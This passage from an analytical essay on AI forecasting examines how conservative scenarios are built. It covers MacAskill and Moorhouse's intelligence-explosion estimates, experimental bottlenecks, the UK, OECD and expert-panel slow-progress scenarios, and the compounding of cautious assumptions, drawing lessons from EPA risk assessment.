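| Inference compute stops growing | 2.5x | 9,500x |
| Algorithms stop improving | 2x | 1,000x |

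The claim holds under the first two changes even if the requirement is 75,000-fold. Under the last two, the projected increase falls slightly or well below the paper's 10,000-fold requirement. So the argument can still hold if growth in either input slows sharply, but it needs some growth in both.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, "compute scaling halts" means that training runs stop growing, while the computing power used to run the models grows a thousandfold. If companies stopped adding chips altogether, the claim would be almost exactly at its break-even point. A power shortage severe enough to stop training runs from growing would presumably hold back inference too, though perhaps less, because companies can spread inference over many sites more easily than a single training run.

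The scenario also assumes, oddly, that AI algorithms improve more slowly than they did in 2025, even though research effort grows ten-million-fold and speeds up technology in general. This assumption makes the scenario more cautious, because algorithms would probably improve faster if that effort helped AI research even slightly.

### What human parity has to mean

The scenario starts from human parity, so it isn't evidence of whether or when AI will get there. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on other evidence for that, such as benchmark scores and the growth of time horizons. They think parity is likely within two decades. The PDF of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls it fairly likely "within the coming years", while the web version gives the coming decade or two. The web version also warns that scaling may bring diminishing gains, and that a model with a high score on PhD-level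 science questions can't necessarily replace a researcher with a PhD.

A conservative case for a dated claim, such as "a century of progress by 2045", would have to make the harsher assumption that training runs stop growing before parity, so that better algorithms have to close the remaining gap. The decade of fast progress might then begin very late or never. Progress could also lag a few years behind the growth in AI research effort that causes it, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge.

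Their definition of parity also matters. A footnote gives it as the point at which AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. Suppose an AI system could do half of all research tasks almost instantly and none of the others. Researchers would spend all their time on the other half and get through twice as much work, so the system would meet this definition. But running ten million times as many copies would add almost nothing, because people would still have to do the remaining tasks.

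The main text uses a stronger definition, under which AI can do "almost all" of the thinking that research requires. The part AI can't do could still be a serious limit. If people must do 5% of the work and nothing can replace them, total research effort can't rise more than 20-fold. A 600-fold rise would require AI to be able to do about 99.8% of the work. The remaining tasks might include choosing a research direction or coordinating with other teams, which MacAskill and Moorhouse list among the things benchmarks leave out.

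In practice the limit wouldn't be so strict, because researchers could reorganise their work to need fewer human decisions. Competition would also push companies to automate whatever was holding them up. Still, a reader should check which kind of parity a forecaster means before applying a growth rate of 5x a year to it.

### When experiments set the pace

The most serious objection is that research also depends on physical work. AI systems may propose many new drugs, but somebody still has to make them, test them on cells and wait for trial results. A review of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine made a similar objection about AI research itself, where the bottleneck is running experiments on computer chips.

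MacAskill and Moorhouse include physical inputs in their formula, C^0.7 × P^0.3. But the formula is of a type called Cobb–Douglas, in which more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another, and in a Cobb–Douglas formula it is 1. If it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output, however much there is of the other.

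Suppose that the elasticity is 0.5 and that thinking and physical work have equal weights. Research effort is then

S = 2 / (1/C + 1/P).

With one unit each of thinking and physical work, research effort is 1. If thinking rises to ten million units and physical work stays at one, the formula gives 2 / (0.0000001 + 1), so research effort slightly less than doubles. Even if research effort fully doubled at the start of the decade, the growth equation would give only about 14 years' worth of progress in ten years.

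The next table shows the effect of a ten million-fold increase in thinking for other elasticities, with physical work fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with equal weights | Research effort with a weight of 0.7 on thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3,200x | 79,000x |
| 0.9 | 130x | 2,600x |
| 0.7 | 5x | 17x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 3.3x |

With MacAskill and Moorhouse's weight of 0.7, research effort reaches the 600-fold requirement only if the elasticity is above about 0.86. With equal weights, the threshold is about 0.95. The claim would therefore still hold if AI research effort grew much less than assumed, but not if the elasticity were much below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse give evidence for the weight of 0.7 but none for the elasticity of 1. That value is convenient and common in economics, but it favors their claim.

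One of their footnotes describes a related problem, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Some experiments have to happen one after another, so as the number of AI researchers grows, they run out of tasks to do in parallel and have to wait for results. The footnote models this by making the pace of progress rise with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds a fixed amount, about 1.7 times today's pace. After seven tenfold increases, progress is about 13 times as fast as today.

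MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a pace 13 times today's is close enough to the tenfold speed-up they need that "the case no longer seems clear". The case is weaker than that, because progress would reach this pace only at the end of the decade. The average over the decade is about seven times today's pace, which gives roughly 70 years of progress instead of a century. Their footnote also doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, which would lower the total further.

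One of their several replies to the objection is that the average pace of technology doesn't depend on its slowest field. Even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, they argue, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance enough to make up the difference. If thinking alone limits the pace of these fields, they would advance about 28 times faster on average in the conservative scenario. For a tenfold speed-up overall, these fields would then have to account for about a third of today's progress, if everything else continued at its present pace.

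A field can also shrink as a share of the economy when it advances quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give farming as an example. It once employed most American workers and now accounts for less than 1% of US output, partly because people didn't want much more food as it became cheaper to produce. If the same happened to software or mathematics, huge advances in those fields would raise total productivity less than the fields' present share of the economy suggests.

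Another reply is that AI researchers would get much more out of each experiment. They could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most useful experiments, then analyse the results closely and reuse old data. In some fields they could replace experiments with simulations. Learning more from each experiment would have the same effect as doing more physical work. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, physical work would have to rise 300-fold to raise research effort 600-fold. Laboratories might achieve the equivalent by, for instance, running ten times as many experiments and learning 30 times as much from each. That seems plausible for materials science but much less so for a five-year drug trial.

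Robots could supply the extra physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect automated factories eventually to build more factories and robots with little human help. In one of their examples, the stock of factories doubles about every two and a half years, growing 16-fold in a decade. A 300-fold increase in that time would require a doubling every 14 or 15 months. They think faster growth is possible, since by their estimate a robot could earn back its cost in under six months. However, they expect growth to start gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots. They also expect rapid technological progress to come first and make better robots possible, so a forecast in which that progress depends on robots can't rely on it to supply them.

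MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that an AI researcher could be an expert in many fields at once, or work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. They note that Einstein didn't arrive at general relativity just by collecting data. These advantages increase the amount and quality of thinking, so they help most where thinking is scarce. They help with experiments only to the extent that better theory makes some of them unnecessary.

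On how AI affects the production of ideas, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite only the economists Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira by name as critics. They answer that these critics mostly model AI that can't replace human researchers, and that their calculations contain an error. This doesn't answer Trammell's point, which applies to AI that can replace human researchers. Despite all these obstacles, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. That is a judgement about how far AI can get around physical limits, and the ten million-fold figure does little to support it.

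### If individual models stop improving

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, examines how AI might develop from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The paper uses AGI to mean a system about as capable as a typical person. Under its definition, ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

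In one cautious projection, spending on AI computing stops growing and the best models may stop improving. Hardware still gives about 1.5x as much computing power per dollar each year, and better algorithms make models about 3x cheaper to run. Together, these make a given AI job about 4.5x cheaper each year, rounded down to 4x in the projection. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work on the scale of the runs that OpenAI used to produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

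At 4x a year, a fixed budget would buy about a million times as much AI work after a decade. That would more than meet even the 75,000-fold requirement, provided the models can do research to begin with. This projection doesn't depend on growing budgets, but like MacAskill and Moorhouse's, it depends heavily on better algorithms, since hardware progress alone would give only a 58-fold increase. Genewein and colleagues also warn that the most useful work may require larger, more expensive models, and that companies may use much of the extra computing power for training and simulations.

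More copies of an AI system could speed up science even if no single copy became smarter. Developers can copy a system together with everything it has learned, and the copies can share new experience much faster than people can. They could also divide a problem and specialise, as people do in a large company. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of fast, human-level systems would fall short of superintelligence as a group.

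Genewein and colleagues think the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle to AI progress. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training more people is slow and expensive, but if the cost of AI work falls 4x a year, a company could afford 18 times as many AI researchers after about two years without spending more. They add that this argument covers only the thinking part of research.

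Whether copies of one model can achieve much more together than separately remains an open question. Genewein and colleagues say that groups of AI systems today gain mainly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial. If the copies all have the same ideas, they will duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do.

The claim seems to have a fairly comfortable margin for duplication. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, λ could fall from 0.75 to about 0.37 in their conservative scenario before the claim failed. If physical inputs stayed fixed and the Cobb–Douglas formula held, λ could fall to about 0.53, at which point a hundred times as many copies would make progress only about 11 times as fast. The economists Ekerdt and Wu also argue that about half of what looks like duplication among human researchers is really a fall in average ability,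 because research attracts the most able people first. Copies of a model don't differ in ability this way, which is a reason to expect a higher λ for AI.

Genewein and colleagues discuss two obstacles that running more copies of AI systems might not remove. One is the difficulty of evaluating results. AI systems can improve their methods only if something reliably distinguishes good results from bad ones, which is harder when people can't judge the work. Mathematics has proof-checking software, but most sciences have nothing comparable.

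The other is the *abstraction barrier*, an idea from co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton, would be very unlikely to work out general relativity or quantum mechanics. If AI systems can only recombine existing concepts, each copy might stay near human level, though a large group of copies could still get further through speed and numbers.

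New concepts would also have to be tested in the physical world. AI systems could propose a law of physics in seconds, but the speed of chemical reactions and living organisms would still limit experiments. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this could limit AI progress itself to the pace of empirical science. They don't know whether this barrier exists, and they treat its importance as an open research question.

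## Slow-progress scenarios in official reports and expert surveys

Models of research effort leave out obstacles like the abstraction barrier because nobody knows how to quantify them. Scenario writers can suppose that AI runs into such an obstacle and describe what follows. Governments and survey researchers have published several slow-progress scenarios for 2030. Before using one as a conservative case, a reader needs to know how slow its progress is and why its writers chose it.

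### From uncertainties to a story

*AI Scenarios 2030* describes how the UK Government Office for Science wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023, in four steps and with the help of more than 70 experts.

1. It chose five *critical uncertainties*, factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI and could turn out very differently. They included AI capability, safety and geopolitics.
2. For each one, it defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.
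3. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that didn't fit together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.
4. It wrote a full narrative for each of the five.

A single wrong judgement in the third step can remove many possible futures. For example, if the team wrongly decided that weak AI systems and very widespread use can't occur together, it would remove 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three of the five uncertainties have two outcomes each (2³ = 8). The experts also voted for variety, so a likely combination could lose to an unlikely one that differed more from the rest.

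The 2026 set has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Across its five scenarios, AI progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and speeds up sharply in "Take-Off".

"Slow Burn" scores 1 for capability, adoption and labour displacement, 3 for distribution and cooperation, and 4 for security. Despite the low capability score, AI keeps improving at a good pace until 2028, when scarce compute, the limits of current designs and a lack of good data for specialised work slow it down. A market correction that year temporarily holds back economic growth. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in fields where results are easy to check, and speeds up AI research without fully automating it. It still struggles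 with open-ended tasks and new insights, and people sometimes have to step in. Job losses mostly affect junior staff who do routine work.

"Open Frontier" has the same capability score, but here geopolitical conflict causes the slowdown by disrupting supply chains. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly catch up with the best closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. A planner who considered only how capable AI would be in 2030 would miss these differences.

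### The OECD's stalled and slowed paths

Hobbs and colleagues organised their four OECD scenarios around the pace of progress. They reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine experts and had a larger expert group review the drafts. Each scenario has scores from 1 to 5 on nine capability indicators, where 5 is roughly human level. The best AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each indicator.

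In "Progress Stalls", those scores are the same in 2030. AI capabilities plateau soon after 2025, although developers make AI easier to use and companies keep finding applications for it. Systems can do short, clearly defined tasks with a lot of human help, but they still make things up, lose track of what they are doing on longer tasks and learn little after deployment. Progress might stall because bigger models and more reasoning training stop helping, compute or data runs short, or investment collapses. No innovation as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, restarts it. Hobbs and colleagues compare this path to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots.

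In "Progress Slows", AI's score for language rises from 3 to 4, while its scores for social interaction, problem solving and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own reasoning) rise from 2 to 3. AI becomes a useful assistant that can use a computer, browse the web and deal with people in simple ways on a user's behalf. Progress slows because researchers have already found the easy improvements, and investors become less willing to pay for bigger training runs as returns fall. The historical comparison is antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and much more slowly afterwards.

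Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolated METR's 50% time horizons for several fields. For the stalled path, they assumed that AI would level off at double the measured horizon. For the slowed path, they made each doubling take 30% longer than the one before. For "Progress Continues," they kept the doubling time constant.

| Field | Measured by 2025 | Stalls, 2030 | Slows, 2030 | Continues, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
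| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Difficult mathematics | 119 minutes | 3 hours | 17 days | Over a month |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Autonomous driving | 93 minutes | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |

The "days" in these estimates are 24 hours long. Eight doublings of 137 minutes come to 585 hours, which is 24 days only at 24 hours of work per day. So "2 days" of software engineering means at least 48 hours of work, more than a normal working week. A reader who assumes eight-hour days will underestimate the length of tasks on the slowed path by a factor of three.

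The paper gives no probabilities. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected something like "Progress Slows" or "Progress Continues", though some found a halt plausible too. Hobbs and colleagues think new algorithms, larger models and more reasoning training will probably bring at least some improvement by 2030. That makes a complete stall hard to believe, but they still include it because the evidence doesn't rule it out.

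The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also presents four scenarios, developed with the OECD, and finds little expert consensus on which is most likely. According to the report, progress could slow if AI products earn too little and companies sharply cut their spending. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms. The report and the OECD paper are not independent sources, because Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, was one of the OECD's nine interviewees, and the report's writing team contributed to the paper.

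The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, likewise includes a plateau among its scenarios for advanced AI.

### The expert panel's slow scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts. The first survey included scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI can do the task about as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's pay.

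In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It matches a competent human assistant on well-scoped tasks of up to an hour, but rarely solves difficult problems in new ways. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though slowly and with occasional human guidance. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. On average, experts assigned a 28% probability to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, leaving about half for the moderate scenario.

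Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objects that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. Users of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard puts the chance of the slow scenario's capabilities arriving by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%. Respondents couldn't choose a scenario with little or no progress, and Bouchard worries that the options anchored their answers towards faster progress.

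The robot comparison is limited because Metaculus set a stricter standard. It asked about a reliable, general robot and set detailed conditions for it. The panel's robot has to work only in some homes and can ask for help, so it could well arrive earlier.

Anchoring is a more serious worry, but measuring it requires asking the question in at least two ways. Bouchard points to a 2023 survey by the same institute in which respondents put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, but at 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw the odds of other rare events. One of the panel report's authors replied that this was mainly a problem with measuring very small probabilities. That seems right, so we can't use the example to estimate how large the effect was in a question with three fairly likely answers.

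The same author, who was not speaking for the institute, also defended the scenarios. Respondents had to choose the one that would *best match* reality, so "slow" includes any slower outcome. A longer list would have tired respondents, and other survey questions cover extreme outcomes better. Some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which another commenter found hard to believe.

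If "slow" includes every outcome slower than the one described, the 28% covers everything from complete stagnation to a world with dishwasher-loading robots, and there is no way to tell how experts divided it across that range. Both the outcome described and the slowest UK scenario involve much more progress than the slowest plausible outcome. *AI Scenarios 2030* warns that a capability score of 1 still means systems far more capable than those of 2026.

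| Slowest scenario | Progress it assumes | What could be slower |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, "Progress Stalls" | Almost none after 2025 | Almost nothing |
| UK, "Slow Burn" | Continues until 2028, then slows | A stall before 2028 |
| Panel, slow progress | Gains in most fields, including household robots | Stagnation, or a lack of progress in any of those fields |

A claim that holds in "Slow Burn" has therefore passed an easier test than one that holds in the OECD scenario where progress stalls. But even a claim about software that holds in both could fail if AI stopped improving at robotics, because a scenario can assume little progress in one ability and much more in another.

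### Predicted votes and probabilities

The institute asked the panel what share of its members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. Bouchard pointed out that these aren't the same: a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote doesn't have a 55% chance of winning.

The pseudonymous titotal worked out the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. In a version of titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The share she should expect is

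0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

Her best answer is 36% because the institute scores predictions by squared error. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely outcome. Both answers differ from her actual probability of 23%.

The calculation can also run backwards, from an expert's prediction to the probability she gives slow progress. Suppose she predicts that 28% of the panel will choose "slow". If she expects 90% of panelists to choose it if progress is slow and 20% if it isn't, her answer implies an 11% chance of slow progress. If she trusts the panel more and expects 95% and 5%, the same answer implies 26%. The survey had no question about how much experts trusted the panel's judgement, so its results can't show which case applies.

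It is also unclear which question respondents were answering. The item was three and a half pages long, and at least one experienced forecaster admitted that he had misread it. The institute mixed up several versions of the question in its own report, so titotal suspects that many respondents confused them too.

The institute corrected the report by early December 2025. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to judge the rapid scenario the closest match to reality. The institute stood by the question because it will be able to check predictions about the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member. It said the error made little difference to its main findings, which rest on several pieces of evidence.

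Titotal accepted that this was only one of 18 questions, but it came closest to asking whether AI would soon transform the world. Titotal proposed asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding questions that the institute can score. This would preserve the institute's test of accuracy and give readers the probabilities they want.

### When events overtake a slow scenario

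A slow scenario can also turn out to be too slow. In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks of up to 274 minutes half the time. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and AI had already passed their 2030 figure when they published their paper in February 2026. METR had by then measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

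The stalled world's plateau was also low to begin with. An annex to the same paper puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 217 minutes, and doubling that would have given a plateau of more than seven hours. Models would soon have passed that too. By the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts its lower end at 5 hours, which is still above the stalled world's figure.

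The slowed scenario may not hold for much longer. Going from 16 hours to 48, the scenario's software figure for 2030, takes about 1.6 doublings. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, that would take about 11 months, and AI would reach the 2030 figure in the spring of 2027.

There are good reasons not to read too much into this. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's graph covers only software tasks, not intelligence in general. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and the systems in the OECD's stalled scenario are also unreliable. When METR required 80% success, Claude Opus 4.5 managed only 27-minute tasks, about the same as older models. The best models have since passed the stalled level at 80% success too. That level is 52 minutes under the OECD's rule, which doubles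 the task length measured for GPT-5, and 80,000 Hours put the best models of September 2026 at about three hours.

Benchmarks may also overstate AI capability, as Naam argues from data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. The OECD's numbers also come from benchmarks, so comparing them with METR's is fair, but the OECD's written description covers work in general.

Part of that description is out of date. The systems in the stalled scenario can do some university-level mathematics, but by October 2026 real systems had solved nearly all of the much harder problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. The scenario's systems also learn poorly after deployment, take part awkwardly in group conversations and can't handle complicated physical surroundings. Neither METR's software tasks nor a mathematics benchmark can show whether real systems have overcome those weaknesses.

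AI could still stall, but at a higher level. Applying the OECD's rule to Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours would put the new plateau at 32 hours. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which AI keeps advancing rapidly until 2027 and then levels off. After reviewing Anthropic's data in the autumn of 2026, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. But METR has no confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

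Scenario writers can keep a stall scenario up to date by publishing the rule behind its number, such as "double the latest measurement", along with the number itself. The UK office instead describes which kinds of work people still do better than AI. Such a description goes out of date more slowly than a measured task length, but it is harder to tell when it has become outdated.

### Planning without probabilities

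Neither the OECD nor the UK office estimates how likely its scenarios are, and readers can't infer the probabilities by counting scenarios. AI progress slows in two of the five UK scenarios, but the office could have written a third slow one without making a slowdown any more likely.

Some decisions don't require scenario probabilities. If one policy works at least as well as another in every scenario and better in some, it is the safer choice, at least among the scenarios considered. More often, a policy helps in some scenarios and wastes money in others. Suppose that preparing the benefits system for mass layoffs costs £10 million and saves £100 million if AI displaces many workers, but saves nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of mass layoffs is above 10%, so an official who puts that chance at 20% and another who puts it at 60% can agree to go ahead. If the preparation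 costs £40 million, the break-even probability rises to 40%, which falls between their estimates, and they have to settle their disagreement or find better evidence.

A set of scenarios can also show when a claim would be false. One example is the claim that, in 2030, AI will have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person 100 hours. This would be false in the OECD's stalled and slowed scenarios but true if progress continues. The experts the OECD interviewed expected progress to roughly follow the slowed or continuing scenario, so their views left the claim in real doubt. Measurements since then have made it more likely, but a policymaker can't tell from the scenarios alone how much more likely.

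Policymakers can watch for the causes of these scenarios as signs of a slowdown, such as disappointing revenue followed by spending cuts, or reasoning training that keeps improving mathematics and coding but nothing else. The UK office suggests using its scenarios for early warning, and it doesn't treat a slowdown as permanent. In its outlook to 2040, "Slow Burn" could end with a new kind of AI design that brings sudden breakthroughs. Some organisations would have used the extra time to prepare, but others could be unprepared.

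## How several cautious assumptions combine

Many conservative cases combine several setbacks, as the UK government's "Slow Burn" scenario does. Each setback can be a sensible choice on its own, with about a one in ten chance of happening, while the combination is far less likely.

### Four factors at their tenth percentiles

Suppose a claim depends on the product of four growth factors: spending on chips, computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and the share of compute that goes to research. For each factor, the forecaster's median is 3x over the period, with a 10% chance of less than 1.5x. Multiplying the medians gives a central case of 81x (3⁴), while multiplying the tenth percentiles gives a conservative case of about 5x (1.5⁴).

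We can find the probability of a product that low by taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. We assume that each factor's logarithm is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and that every pair of factors has the same correlation ρ.

1. The tenth percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations below the median. Four factors at their tenth percentiles therefore put the sum 4 × 1.28σ, or 5.13σ, below its median.
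2. The variance of the sum is 4σ² + 12ρσ². Each of the four factors contributes σ², and each of the six pairs contributes 2ρσ².
3. If the factors are independent, ρ is 0 and the sum has a standard deviation of 2σ. The conservative case is then 5.13/2, or 2.56, standard deviations below the median. A normal variable falls that low about 0.5% of the time.
4. If ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation is √10 × σ, or 3.16σ, and the case is only 1.62 standard deviations below the median. If ρ is 1, the standard deviation is 4σ and the case is 1.28 below, just like each factor on its own.

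| Correlation between factors | Standard deviation of the sum | Chance of a product of about 5 or less | Tenth percentile of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2σ | 0.5% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 3.16σ | 5% | 9 |
| 1 | 4σ | 10% | 5 |

The 0.5% is the chance that the product falls to 5 or below, and only the product matters for the claim. The product can fall that far when one factor is very low and the others are mediocre. The chance that all four factors land in their bottom 10% at once is much smaller, at 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, if the factors are independent.

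The chance of a result below the combined case drops from 0.5% with four independent factors to less than 0.1% with six. It rises when one factor accounts for most of the uncertainty, reaching about 2% if one of the four has a σ four times as large as the others. A forecaster who wants a tenth-percentile product from four equally uncertain factors should set each at about its 26th percentile if they are independent, or its 16th if their correlation is 0.5.

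In AI forecasting, the correlations are probably well above zero, because the same investors pay for chips, data centres and researchers, and an investment crash would reduce all three together. If there were a 10% chance of a crash that pushed every factor to its tenth percentile or below, the chance of a product of 5 or less would be at least 10%, even if the factors looked independent in ordinary years. But some correlations are negative. A chip can't train a model and serve customers at the same time, so less compute for one can mean more for the other.

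If the claim needs only a fivefold product, it holds in the conservative case. The forecaster's distributions then give it a 99.5% chance of being true if the factors are independent, and a 90% chance if they are perfectly correlated. So the forecaster can defend the claim without knowing the correlation, if the distributions and the model are right.

Failing the conservative case tells us much less about a claim than passing it does. If the factors are independent, a claim that needs a sixfold product has a 99% chance of being true, and one that needs a hundredfold product has about a 42% chance, yet both fail this case. Showing that a claim fails when everything goes badly therefore doesn't show that it is unlikely. Readers would learn more from knowing how many assumptions had to go badly before the claim failed.

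### Compounding caution in risk regulation

Regulators of cancer risks ran into this problem decades ago. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated those risks. The agency estimated how much of a chemical reached the environment, how much of it reached people, and how much cancer that exposure would cause, and it made cautious choices at every stage. For example, it assumed that manufacturers would use new dyes for 40 years, more than three times their average economic life. For maximum individual risk, it assumed that a person spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. It converted doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13-fold.

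The exaggerations in cautious assumptions multiply, even though each assumption may look prudent. If assessors multiply five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, they overestimate the risk 32-fold. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried only two values for each of three factors and got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. Nobody could say which combination was best, but standard procedure would have picked the most cautious value for each factor.

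Burmaster and Harris (1993) made a similar complaint about Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated sites, in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*. The EPA had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above its target. But its guidance made assessors combine so many cautious assumptions that the resulting clean-ups would protect people far more than this rule required. A forecaster who wants a tenth-percentile case makes the same mistake by setting every input in the four-factor example at its tenth percentile, which produces a much more extreme result.

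Uneven caution can also put risks in the wrong order. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a substance A that is twice as dangerous as B. If assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator may ban B, the safer substance. Something like this could have happened in the debate over leaded petrol in the 1980s. Critics of a tighter limit on lead worried that it would increase benzene, a carcinogen. The EPA had extrapolated benzene's risk from workers who breathed more than 1,000 times the usual concentration, but it counted only those harms from lead that researchers had documented near existing exposures.

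A claim that fails in a case with six cautious inputs may well be more probable than one that holds in a case with two, because the six-input case is much more extreme. If the inputs are independent, equally uncertain and set at their tenth percentiles, the two-input case is at the 3.5th percentile and the six-input case is below the 0.1th. Readers who compare claims across AI forecasts without accounting for this difference can misjudge which claim is better supported.

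Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that assessors give a range of estimates with a probability for each, and that policymakers use the expected value. If a chemical has a 90% chance of causing cancer in 1 person in 100,000 and a 10% chance of causing it in 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. A policymaker who wants to be more careful about cancer can give more weight to preventing it without exaggerating how likely it is.

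An average can also hide people who face much greater danger. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, an article in Resources, cites an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The group estimated that about 5% of preschool children ate substantially more food containing the chemical Alar than the average child, and that their extra cancer risk approached 1 in 1,000. A regulator has good reason to look at those children separately and report the upper end of the range, but not to multiply several upper-end values together.

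### An estimate of digital minds

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gives a good example of how far multiplied inputs can spread. By *digital minds* he means AI systems with traits such as agency, personality and intelligence that make them natural candidates for moral consideration. Whether they would really be conscious is a separate question, which he leaves open. One of his methods estimates how many such systems the world's AI chips could run at once:

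number of minds = total compute × share used for digital minds / compute per mind.

Total compute here means the peak number of operations per second that the world's AI chips could perform. Shiller's five scenarios for it differ in how much they assume chip production and computing power per dollar will grow.

| Scenario | Gain in computing power per dollar | Growth in chip production | Operations per second in 2050 |
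|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | None | None | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Rather conservative | 4x | 3x | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Moderate | 16x | 10x | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Rather optimistic | 64x | 25x | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Highly optimistic | 512x | 50x | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

Even in the highly conservative scenario, total compute grows for some years, because companies keep using old chips while they buy new ones. Across the five scenarios, total compute varies by a factor of 30,000. The share used for digital minds ranges from 0.001% to 10%, a factor of 10,000. The compute per mind ranges from 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second, based on the small language model Llama-2 7B, to 10¹⁵, based on the human brain, which adds another factor of about 700.

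The world in 2050 could run about 1,000 digital minds if every input takes the value that yields the fewest, and about 220 trillion if every input takes the value that yields the most. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 200 billion.

A plausible range would be much narrower. If each input's range ran from its 10th to its 90th percentile and the inputs were independent, an 80% interval for the number of minds would span a factor of about 4.5 million, and the lowest combination would be at roughly the 1.4th percentile. Shiller doesn't assign such percentiles. He also suggests that people might use plentiful compute less carefully and find other important uses for it. The share going to digital minds would then tend to be smaller when total compute was larger, which would narrow the interval further.

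The scenario labels describe only one of the three inputs. Shiller's headline "moderate" estimate combines moderate compute with a share of 0.01% and the small language model, and gives about 2.3 billion minds in 2050. The same scenario gives 3.3 million with the human-brain figure instead. A reader who sees only the word "moderate" can't tell that the estimate uses the smallest compute requirement in the range.

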